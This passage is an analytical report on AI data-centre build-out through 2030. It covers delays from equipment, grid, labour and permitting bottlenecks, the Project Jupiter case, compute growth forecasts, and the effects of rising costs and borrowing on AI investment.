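SemiAnalysis's forecast could be wrong even though it hasn't changed, and the firm sells it to investors, so what developers delivered is a better test. A complete count for 2026 won't be possible until the year ends. The best evidence so far comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because outside developers had delivered capacity late. Everything except the computing equipment costs roughly $14 billion per gigawatt, so if all $5 billion had been for buildings, it would cover about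 a third of a gigawatt. The four largest cloud companies together still spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, though higher memory prices explain some of the increase.

Construction of data centre space for lease reached a record in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of capacity in the main US markets was vacant, according to figures from the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Developers were still finishing buildings, and tenants were leasing nearly all of the space.

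SemiAnalysis was therefore more accurate about the capacity that the largest companies were counting on for 2026. Its small revisions fit Microsoft's small cut, and both suggest that leased buildings are delayed more often than those hyperscalers build for themselves. Sightline and SynMax were probably more accurate about whether announced dates hold, especially at the biggest campuses. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in September Goldman Sachs expected only 50–60% of planned capacity to come online in the next two years. A total based on announcements should be cut by about half, but an estimate based on tracking individual sites needs much less correction.

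### Why projects run late

**Electrical equipment and turbines.** Factories can't make transformers fast enough, even though transformers are a small part of a data centre's budget and buyers would pay double to avoid a year's delay. Reinhausen, for example, takes three to five years to supply a bushing for large transformers, and the whole high-voltage system has to wait for it. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold the output of their main equipment lines three to four years ahead.

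Expanding production takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in South Boston in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers allocate production slots partly by who pays first. For on-site power systems, Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers commonly pay 10–15% up front to hold a place in the queue, and that the electrical suppliers most focused on data centres earn margins above 20%. Some US companies have turned to Chinese makers instead. The SemiAnalysis researchers think xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan.

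Cancelled data centres would do little to shorten these queues. Most of them never ordered equipment, and if an order is cancelled, the next buyer takes the slot.

**Grid connections.** A company that wants a large supply of power has to apply to the utility or grid operator, which studies whether its lines and power stations can meet the demand and plans any upgrades. Speculative applications have overloaded this process. By April 2026, the operator of most of the Texas grid was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the highest demand Texas has ever had. SemiAnalysis estimates that projects accounting for 311 gigawatts of that will never be built. A Texas law now makes applicants pay at least $100,000 for a study and show that they control the land, which has slowed new requests.

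Even a signed contract may not guarantee electricity. T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that US utilities have agreed to supply large users with 183 gigawatts, about 22% of the country's peak demand. Utilities that own only the wires, and have no duty to make sure anyone generates the power, made 58% of these commitments by capacity. On the PJM grid, which serves much of the eastern US, utilities have promised large users three times as much power as new generation is likely to provide.

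Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own power, but then they join the queue for gas turbines. Turbines ordered in 2025 are due for delivery between 2028 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Only 3% of the projects due in 2026 intended to rely entirely on on-site power. Projects with some on-site power make up fewer than 10% of all announced sites but nearly half of the announced capacity, so the turbine shortage matters most for the largest campuses.

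**Workers.** In a 2026 survey by two construction industry bodies, 58% of contractors said data centres were increasing competition for workers, and 36% said they were making jobs harder to fill. Data centre jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work, according to research by Skillit, which matches tradespeople with contractors, cited by Scripps News. Some of that gap may come from longer hours or more specialised jobs.

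Higher wages alone would not stop many projects. If wages make up a third of the roughly $14 billion per gigawatt spent on everything except computing equipment, raising them by 32% would add about $1.5 billion, or 4%, to the total cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. The shortage of electricians is a harder problem. They take years to train, so an employer who pays more mostly hires them away from other building sites. Some developers are moving work into factories, which reduces the number of skilled workers needed on site.

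**Local opposition.** Opponents blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of US projects in 2025, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch (cited in S&P Global, 2026). Latitude Media reports that $98 billion of that came between March and June. The totals probably overstate the effect on supply, because developers who withdraw a plan in one county often build in another. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that moratoriums (temporary bans on new data centres) have mostly appeared where nobody was building one. Maine came close to passing the first statewide ban, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of capacity there.

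That argument is weaker now than it was in June. Texas has more planned data centre capacity than any other state, and its incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned against approving new data centres until the legislature passes stronger protections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer*. It is much less clear whether she can hold up projects that already have land and permits.

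Congress has moved in the opposite direction. A permitting law that passed both houses by early December 2026 gives federal agencies one year for a short environmental review and two for a full one, according to Mintz's *Washington Update* (2026). It also gives opponents only 150 days to sue and makes large data centres pay the full added cost of serving them. Senum reports in *The Foghorn Legislative Brief*, an advocacy newsletter, that the president signed it on 3 December, but Mintz's briefing from the next day describes it as awaiting signature. The law could shorten federal reviews, but state and county permits cause many of the delays.

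### Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has run into most of these problems. In February 2025 the state signed an agreement with the company behind the proposal. That September the county approved $165 billion in bonds for the project, and an environmental law group later sued over how the commissioners held the vote, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). Construction began late in 2025.

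By October 2026, Project Jupiter had more than 4,000 workers on site and its buildings were close to completion (KRWG, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, 2026), but the buildings had no power.

| What the site needs | Early plan | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | construction from late 2025 | close to completion |
| Air permit | decision in April 2026 | hearing set for 7 December, with requests to delay it |
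| Gas pipeline | in service by 15 August 2026 | company expects 1 February 2027 |
| On-site power plant | running by late 2026 | construction not started |

The developers first planned two gas-fired power plants. They applied for permits to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at each, because a plant above that level faces a stricter review. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. One application listed 34 turbines from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase", which shows that the developers had not secured them.

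Each redesign of Project Jupiter addressed one objection but added months to the project. In April 2026 its developers switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. They expected the fuel cells to emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides. The switch avoided the turbine shortage and most of the nitrogen oxide emissions, but the site still needed the gas and a permit. In October the state disclosed new modelling in which pollutant concentrations had doubled. Oracle then announced another redesign to cut greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Colin Cox, an attorney for the environmental group Center for Biological Diversity, said the new modelling meant that experts would have to start their analysis over, KRWG reports.

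The gas was to come through a pipeline nearly 18 miles long and costing about $60 million, according to Construction Owners. That is less than 0.05% of the $165 billion. About 16 miles cross federal land, where officials sped up their review, but the state's land commissioner twice refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In the second refusal, in July, the commissioner cited environmental concerns and how little the state would earn, according to D'Ammassa's *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (2026). The federal energy regulator also opened a full review of the route in May. In October the state's attorney general argued that this review had to cover the data centre's emissions too, because the pipeline's only purpose is to supply the data centre, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (2026).

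In September Oracle sent its developer a force majeure notice, a formal warning that events outside its control might cause delay, while telling the public that the project was on schedule. Oracle then considered trucking in gas, as it had done for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City. Freedom Bunker's *From Force Majeure To Forced Haulage* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that trucked gas costs about four times as much as gas at a pipeline hub.

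The price alone would not rule that out. Electricity for a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $0.6 billion a year. Even if that bill quadrupled, the data centre's yearly cost would rise by $1.8 billion, or about 21%. Half a million accelerators rented at $3 an hour each would bring in about $13 billion a year. The number of trucks is a bigger problem. One large trailer holds enough gas to supply 100 megawatts for about 40 minutes, so a 100-megawatt first phase would need 36 trailers a day. The full 2.45 gigawatts would need nearly 900 a day, or about one every minute and a half.

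Trucks also don't remove the need for an air permit. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reports that in early November the state and the developers both asked to postpone the December hearing. This was the developers' first request to delay the permit.

Oracle told investors in June that customers would get capacity in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects first power only in 2029. Oracle's date now looks very hard to meet, since workers can't start on the power plant until the state issues a permit. But the SemiAnalysis date may be too pessimistic. If the federal review takes one year from May 2026, the pipeline could be ready in the second half of 2027, and trucks could supply a small first phase sooner. If the attorney general wins a full environmental study and it takes two years, pipeline construction could not start until mid-2028,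 and 2029 would be realistic.

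## How fast can AI compute grow through 2030?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI, which published both rates in October 2026, also found hints that growth has kept slowing since 2024, but these hints are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Meanwhile, the computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

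Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It described this as growth in total available capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The estimate is higher than the newer one mainly because it includes the 2023 surge.

### Why some kinds of compute grow faster than others

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
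| World AI compute sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× |
| World stock of AI compute | 2025 | about 3× |
| Largest single data centre | August 2024 to May 2026 | about 3.3× |
| OpenAI's compute | 2024 and 2025 | about 4× |
| World capacity to run AI agents | year to late 2026 | 4.6× |
| Compute used to train leading language models | since 2020 | about 5× |

All of these are Epoch AI estimates. The training figure, from Epoch AI, has a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6.

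A company's compute can grow faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share of the chips. A training run's compute can grow faster than its company's if the run uses a larger share of the company's chips or uses them for longer. Neither can go on forever, because a share can't exceed 100%, so in the long run growth in world supply limits nearly everything else in the table.

The largest data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site doubled about every seven months. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, slightly ahead of that trend, but plans for later record sites fall behind it. Google's Goodnight site should set the next record in October 2027 with 2.0 million, when the trend would give about 3.9 million. Meta's Hyperion should reach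 3.7 million in January 2028, against about 5.2 million on trend. Sites that large take years to build, so few unannounced ones could fill the gap, and some of the announced ones will probably be late.

The 4.6-fold growth in capacity for AI agents comes mostly from chips with better memory and faster links between them. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache but does only a few calculations on each byte. Large models also run across many chips, which exchange results for every token.

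Memory size also matters. A group of eight H100s, H200s or B200s holds about 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of HBM, while a GB200 or GB300 rack holds 14 to 20 terabytes, according to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A model with several trillion parameters needs several terabytes, so it runs much better on the rack.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index counts memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Computing power alone grew 2.6 times in one year, and each unit of it did about 1.8 times as much agent work. Some of that gain can happen only once, because adding memory and links between chips does little when they no longer limit the processor. Agent capacity should then grow at about the same rate as computing power.

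### The argument that longer lead times slow growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because bigger projects take longer to finish. It estimated the lead time at each scale of investment by a single AI lab:

| Investment in compute | What takes the time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying GPUs | about half a year |
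| about $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| about $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
| about $300 billion | building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors could skip the smaller steps and pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expected investors to pay for one step and see what it earned before deciding on the next, so longer lead times would mean longer waits between steps.

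OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and Epoch AI estimated that this was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI thought longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same delay. Each 2.2-fold step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so it adds about a third of a year to the lead time. If the first step takes one year, the next four take 1.34, 1.68, 2.03 and 2.37 years. OpenAI then has about $770 billion of compute, and part of a sixth step takes it to $1 trillion. The total is a little over nine years, compared with a little over five if every step took one year.

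Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years.

So far, the predicted slowdown has not happened. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending to about $50 billion in 2026, and in November Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. Both rates are well above the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI had expected to slow. The largest single sites also grew faster than before. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while that of the largest data centres has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

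The first half of the argument was right, as the long waits for transformers, turbines and chip factories show. But investors paid for new projects before earlier ones were finished, because they could see returns from labs' existing compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Buyers also began ordering years ahead, as the five-year memory contracts show.

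Leading labs could also rent existing data centres, which involves almost no lead time. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

### How much compute can leading labs still take from others?

The five AI developers with the most computing power used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. The estimate for DeepMind could be off by more than half a million in either direction, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other services.

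Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but many were not yet running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were in use and the five labs had 38% of them. If they take six months, 12 million were in use and the labs had about half. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% in the first case and 24% in the second.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) examines how long the two labs can keep outgrowing the rest. If they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world total grows only 2.5 times a year, their share doubles in about a year and a half and reaches 80% in three years, around the end of 2028.

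After that, the two labs could grow only as fast as total supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even after accounting for better chips. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI had begun speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

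OpenAI's plans imply somewhat slower growth in its power capacity. Its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and it expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025. Its compute would grow faster, because newer chips do more work per watt.

Lead times may therefore limit scaling a few years later than the lead-time argument predicts. Labs that have used up the existing compute will have to wait for new factories and power plants, and will face the longest lead times in Epoch AI's table.

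### What forecasters think will limit growth

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progress speeding up sharply during 2027. Its hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and chip output would grow by a factor of 1.65. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging would limit that output, because makers could double their capacity each year but would lose some of the gain as the parts became harder to make.

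Dean's forecast has been a little too low so far. It put the stock at 18 million at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. Its forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million. If 2026 sales were 2.5 times 2025 sales, the total would be about 53 million.

TSMC's 3 nm process was already scarce in 2026, when AI took almost 60% of its output. Dean had wrongly called a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028, and had estimated that AI would take no more than about 40% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity by 2027. Dean expected wafers to slow growth in chip output to 1.25 times a year after 2027. With efficiency still improving 1.35 times a year, compute would then grow about 1.7 times a year, and this slower growth may start earlier than Dean expected.

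*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) identifies funding as the limit on compute growth. The largest training systems went from about 24,000 A100s in 2022 to a planned 400,000 or more Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026, a 160-fold increase in computing power, or 3.55 times a year. Price-performance improved only about 1.4 times a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. If costs kept rising at the same rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first figure was barely plausible and the second impossible unless AI had become an enormous commercial success.

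Once spending stops growing, compute grows only through improvements in price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculated that repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050. A commenter objected that chip designers' large profit margins would shrink, making compute cheaper. Nesov replied that this would save at most about three years, but later allowed for some growth in spending and moved the date to around 2045, which implies that compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year.

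The argument depends on AI revenue, which has grown much faster since Nesov wrote it. In 2026 Nesov described a gentler slowdown, in which the largest practical model grows tenfold in the year to 2026, tenfold again in the two years to 2028, and tenfold again in the four years to 2032. Nesov's rough guesses for training compute rise 200-fold between 2026 and 2031, or 2.9 times a year, but they assume that labs can devote 10 gigawatts to a single model by 2031.

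Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from 2026, gives the lowest growth by the end of the decade. It says world AI compute historically grew 3.4 times a year and now grows around 2.2 times, and it expects growth to slow to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of the shortage of EUV lithography machines. Europe 2031 expects less AI compute in 2030 than the 435 gigawatts estimated in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project has also lowered its own expectations, writing in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that it expects growth in training compute to slow.

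The most cautious forecast is already out of date. In August 2025 the market researcher Omdia expected sales of AI chips for data centres to rise from $207 billion in 2025 to $286 billion in 2030. If sales grew 70% in 2026, in line with cloud companies' capital spending, they would reach about $350 billion that year, more than Omdia forecast for 2030.

| Forecast | Published | What limits growth | Expected growth | Position in December 2026 |
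|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | April 2025 | HBM and packaging, then wafers | 2.25× a year to 2027, then about 1.7× | a little low so far; wafers ran short early |
| Epoch AI, on lead times | 2025 | long projects and cautious investors | OpenAI reaches $1 trillion of compute around 2035 | overtaken so far; labs' spending grew faster |
| Nesov | 2025 | funding | 3.55× a year to 2028, then 1.4× | open; depends on AI revenue |
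| Omdia | August 2025 | maturing market | $286 billion of AI chips in 2030 | history; probably passed in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, on labs' share | May 2026 | total supply, once labs have taken most of it | leading labs slow to the world's rate within a few years | current |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | EUV machines | 2.2× a year, falling to 1.25× by 2031 | current |

The forecasts disagree less than they appear to in the table. Most describe growth slowing to between 1.25 and 1.7 times a year, and they differ mainly on when that happens.

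### Three cases to 2030

Growth in compute equals growth in spending times growth in price-performance. This identity shows how much these limits matter. The inputs below are illustrative.

Every case starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them during that year. Sales grow 2.5 times in 2026, to 33 million, which brings the total to 53 million. Spending on AI data centres in 2026 is $1 trillion. The cases then differ from 2027 to 2030:

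- **Steady growth.** Spending rises 1.5 times a year and price-performance 1.4 times. The spending figure is a little below the recent trend, since the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), or about 1.6 times a year.
- **Expensive memory.** Spending is the same, but memory stays dear through 2027 and only starts to get cheaper in 2028. Price-performance improves 1.2 times a year in 2027 and 2028, then 1.6 times a year as memory prices fall.
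- **Tight financing.** Price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, but spending rises only 1.1 times.

| Case | Growth in compute bought per year | Total sold by end of 2028 | Total sold by end of 2030 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 2.1× | 270 million | 1,230 million | $5.1 trillion |
| Expensive memory | 1.8×, then 2.4× | 220 million | 1,100 million | $5.1 trillion |
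| Tight financing | 1.54× | 180 million | 490 million | $1.5 trillion |

With steady growth, buyers get 33 × 2.1 = 70 million H100-equivalents in 2027, which brings the total to 123 million. The same calculation gives the figures for later years.

Expensive memory mostly delays growth. Total compute is 18% below the steady-growth case at the end of 2028 but 10% below it at the end of 2030, because cheaper memory restores much of the lost price-performance. The loss would be larger if high prices led investors to cut their spending.

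Tight financing is a real possibility, and it would reduce compute far more, leaving the world with 60% less in 2030 than under steady growth. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further growth would depend increasingly on borrowing. Chip designers could offset some of this loss by accepting lower profits. A one-time price cut of 30% would let the same money buy 1.4 times as much compute, equal to about one extra year of progress.

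The steady-growth case runs into physical limits before 2030. Dean expected a data centre to need 0.55 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2027, down from 1.3 in 2023. If that decline continued, the figure would be about 0.29 in 2030. The 650 million H100-equivalents bought that year would then need around 190 gigawatts, close to the 200-gigawatt ceiling in Patel's lithography calculation.

At the lower limit of 100 gigawatts, which leaves half of the EUV machines to other products, AI could add about 350 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Sales would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 a year since 2026, and the total would be around 770 million. The total would be lower if chip efficiency improved more slowly than Dean's trend.

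Total AI compute therefore seems most likely to reach 500 to 800 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, which is 25 to 40 times the total at the end of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 2.1 billion.

Most of the slowdown would probably come after 2027. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow 50–60% in 2027. If each gigabyte of HBM also supported 35% more computing power than before, AI compute sales would still roughly double that year.

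## How do higher costs affect AI investment and other buyers?

Growth in AI compute depends on how much companies spend, but part of their extra spending in 2026 only covered higher prices. On 29 April, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it would invest roughly $190 billion over the calendar year, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. The same day, Meta (2026) raised its own forecast by $10 billion, to $125–145 billion, mainly because of component prices and to a lesser extent because of extra data centre costs for later years.

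### Taking price rises out of spending

Microsoft's plan would have cost $165 billion without the higher component prices, which added about 15% to the budget. About two-thirds of its capital spending goes to short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs. If all the price increases fell on that equipment, it cost about 25% more than it would have otherwise. This estimate is rough because Microsoft didn't say which earlier prices it used for comparison, and memory prices kept rising after April.

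Nominal spending is the money as paid, and real spending is the same money with price changes removed. To get from one to the other, divide:

growth factor of quantity = growth factor of spending / growth factor of prices

If spending on compute rises 60% while prices rise 25%, the quantity bought rises 28% (1.60 / 1.25 = 1.28). This is less than the 35-point difference between the two percentages because the buyer also pays the higher price on the extra units.

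Microsoft's capital spending rose 29% in one quarter, from $31.9 billion in January–March to $41 billion in April–June. The company had expected about $5 billion of that increase, more than half, to come from higher component prices rather than more equipment. Without the higher prices, spending would have been about $36 billion, 13% more than in the previous quarter.

A company's capital expenditure forecast can change even when prices and quantities do not. In July, Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing its plans. It had decided that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15, so many future leases will no longer count as capital expenditure. The later cut to $170 billion did mean that less equipment would arrive in 2026, because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late.

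The four largest cloud companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If higher prices added 15% to all their budgets, as they did to Microsoft's, the real increase was about 60%. It was probably a little lower, since memory cost more by then than in April.

The result also depends on which price spending is divided by. Dividing by the price of components shows how much more equipment a company bought. Dividing by the price of computing power shows how much more compute it bought, and that price has been falling because each new chip does more. For example, if spending rises 60% and price-performance improves by 24%, the company buys nearly twice as much compute, even though each component costs more. The 24% improvement is the rate that would follow from a 20% rise in the price of comparable chips.

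Official price indexes are a poor guide to how higher costs affect AI investment or other buyers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes price indexes for computers and semiconductors, with separate indexes for imports and for American producers' sales. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes price indexes for business investment in computers. These broad categories mix AI servers with office laptops, and the index for American producers misses chips made in Taiwan. Statisticians prefer to track the price of an identical product over time, which is difficult when a chip with several times the performance replaces the old one every year or two.

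In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) used South Korean semiconductor export prices as a proxy for memory costs, since Samsung and SK hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM. It charted Epoch AI's data for GPU costs. The Korean prices track memory costs well, but they include memory for phones and PCs and exclude the processor dies that TSMC makes.

### What the build-out adds to GDP

Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives a total of about 1.5%, including about 0.8% related to AI. The rest is close to the average share from 2015 to 2022.

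To estimate the AI-related part, Epoch AI adds spending on computers above the earlier trend, spending on data centre construction, and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. This method counts all above-trend computer spending as AI-related. Some businesses bought new PCs in 2025 because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10, so the estimate may be slightly too high.

A share of 1.4% doesn't mean that the build-out produced 1.4% of American output. GDP counts only what a country produces itself:

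GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion includes about $24 billion of servers and networking equipment. If three-quarters of that equipment by value is imported, building the data centre in the United States raises investment by $38 billion and imports by $18 billion. American GDP therefore rises by only $20 billion, mostly from construction. The other $18 billion is output in Taiwan, South Korea, Mexico and elsewhere.

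Trade data don't always show where the work took place. Many of the computers that the US imports come from Mexico but contain mostly Taiwanese chips, according to the economics newsletter Apricitas. Mexico's imports from Taiwan reached an annual rate of $80 billion in October 2025, up 315% in twelve months. The price of an imported server also includes the profit margin of an American chip designer such as Nvidia, and that margin adds to US GDP only if the accounts record it as earned in the US.

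AI-related investment went from almost nothing to 0.8% of GDP in about three years, or 0.27 percentage points a year. If imports account for half of it, as in the example, the build-out directly added roughly 0.13 points a year to American growth. It probably added more recently, since spending has been accelerating.

Running data centres also adds to GDP. Apricitas calculates that the computing infrastructure industry, which sells data-centre services, contributed 0.57 percentage points to annualised US GDP growth of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025. That was one strong quarter, and the industry includes cloud services unrelated to AI. But this output is produced in the US even when the servers are imported, so it may come to matter more than construction.

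Higher memory prices raise investment as a share of GDP without raising output. An American buyer who pays $1,000 more for imported memory adds $1,000 to both investment and imports, so GDP stays the same.

### Is money itself a limit?

Higher prices also use up cash that companies could have spent on more capacity. Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, of $18.6 billion for July–September. That is less than Microsoft's $25 billion for more expensive components.

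Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would start to outspend their operating cash flow in the third quarter, and Meta did. Its operations brought in $32.8 billion that quarter and its capital spending was $34.9 billion, so its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, down from $12.4 billion at the start of the year. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027, but it had signed $329 billion of data centre leases that had not yet begun, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. That is nearly six times the $58 billion its operations brought in during July–September, though the payments will be spread over many years.

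The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of debt that year, as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That is more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to World Journal. The hyperscalers owe more than $4 trillion, including commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, such as leases and guarantees.

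The Bank called this financing "complex, circular and opaque". For example, Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) describes how Nvidia guarantees the obligations of some companies that buy its chips. If AI revenue disappointed, those companies might stop buying chips and default on their debts, and Nvidia would lose sales and have to pay on the guarantees at the same time.

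AI-linked borrowing may have to grow much more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money, or roughly $500 billion a year, coming from outside the hyperscalers. Dünya's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* reports a later Bank assessment that AI-linked borrowing worldwide had already reached about $450 billion in 2026.

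Other borrowers seem to have suffered little so far. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other businesses or governments. By November the Bank thought AI borrowing could become large enough to push up interest rates around the world, which would raise costs for governments and households. Worries about AI companies had pushed the main share indices down 4–6% over three months, but Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports limited effects on other markets.

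Neoclouds find it harder to raise money. The Bank found that some private credit funds, which lend directly to companies in place of banks, had become choosier about data centre deals. CoreWeave's bonds were yielding about 18%. Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with neoclouds, and one of them, IREN, moved a revenue target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

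An interest rate like that would make a data centre more expensive to own. If the same gigawatt site's computing and networking equipment lasts five years and its buildings and fittings fifteen, its yearly cost is about $8.5 billion at an 8% cost of capital, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. At 18%, it is about $11.3 billion, or a third more, and the owner's cost per chip-hour would rise from $1.70–2.00 to roughly $2.30–2.70. Few neoclouds would pay 18% on all their funding, since lenders usually charge less for loans secured on chips or customer contracts. But falling rents on multi-year leases leave neoclouds less room to absorb even part of the increase.

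Whether finance already limits AI compute depends on the company. The Information interviewed executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, and describes capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of compute. All three have to raise money for chips before they can earn anything from them.

By contrast, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth. A lab that rents its compute can leave much of the borrowing to data centre owners, and its contracts help them get loans. Epoch AI published this in August, before the troubles of late autumn and while Anthropic's revenue was growing unusually fast. A lab with weaker sales might not get the same terms.

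For hyperscalers, physical delays still matter more than money. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48% in July–September despite late deliveries, and customers wanted more than it could supply. But hyperscalers and labs rent a lot of capacity from neoclouds. If neoclouds can't borrow in 2027, these larger customers will get data centres late or not at all. That makes the tight-financing case for 2030 more likely than it looked in the summer, though a few weeks of falling prices don't establish a trend.

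### Which buyers lose out?

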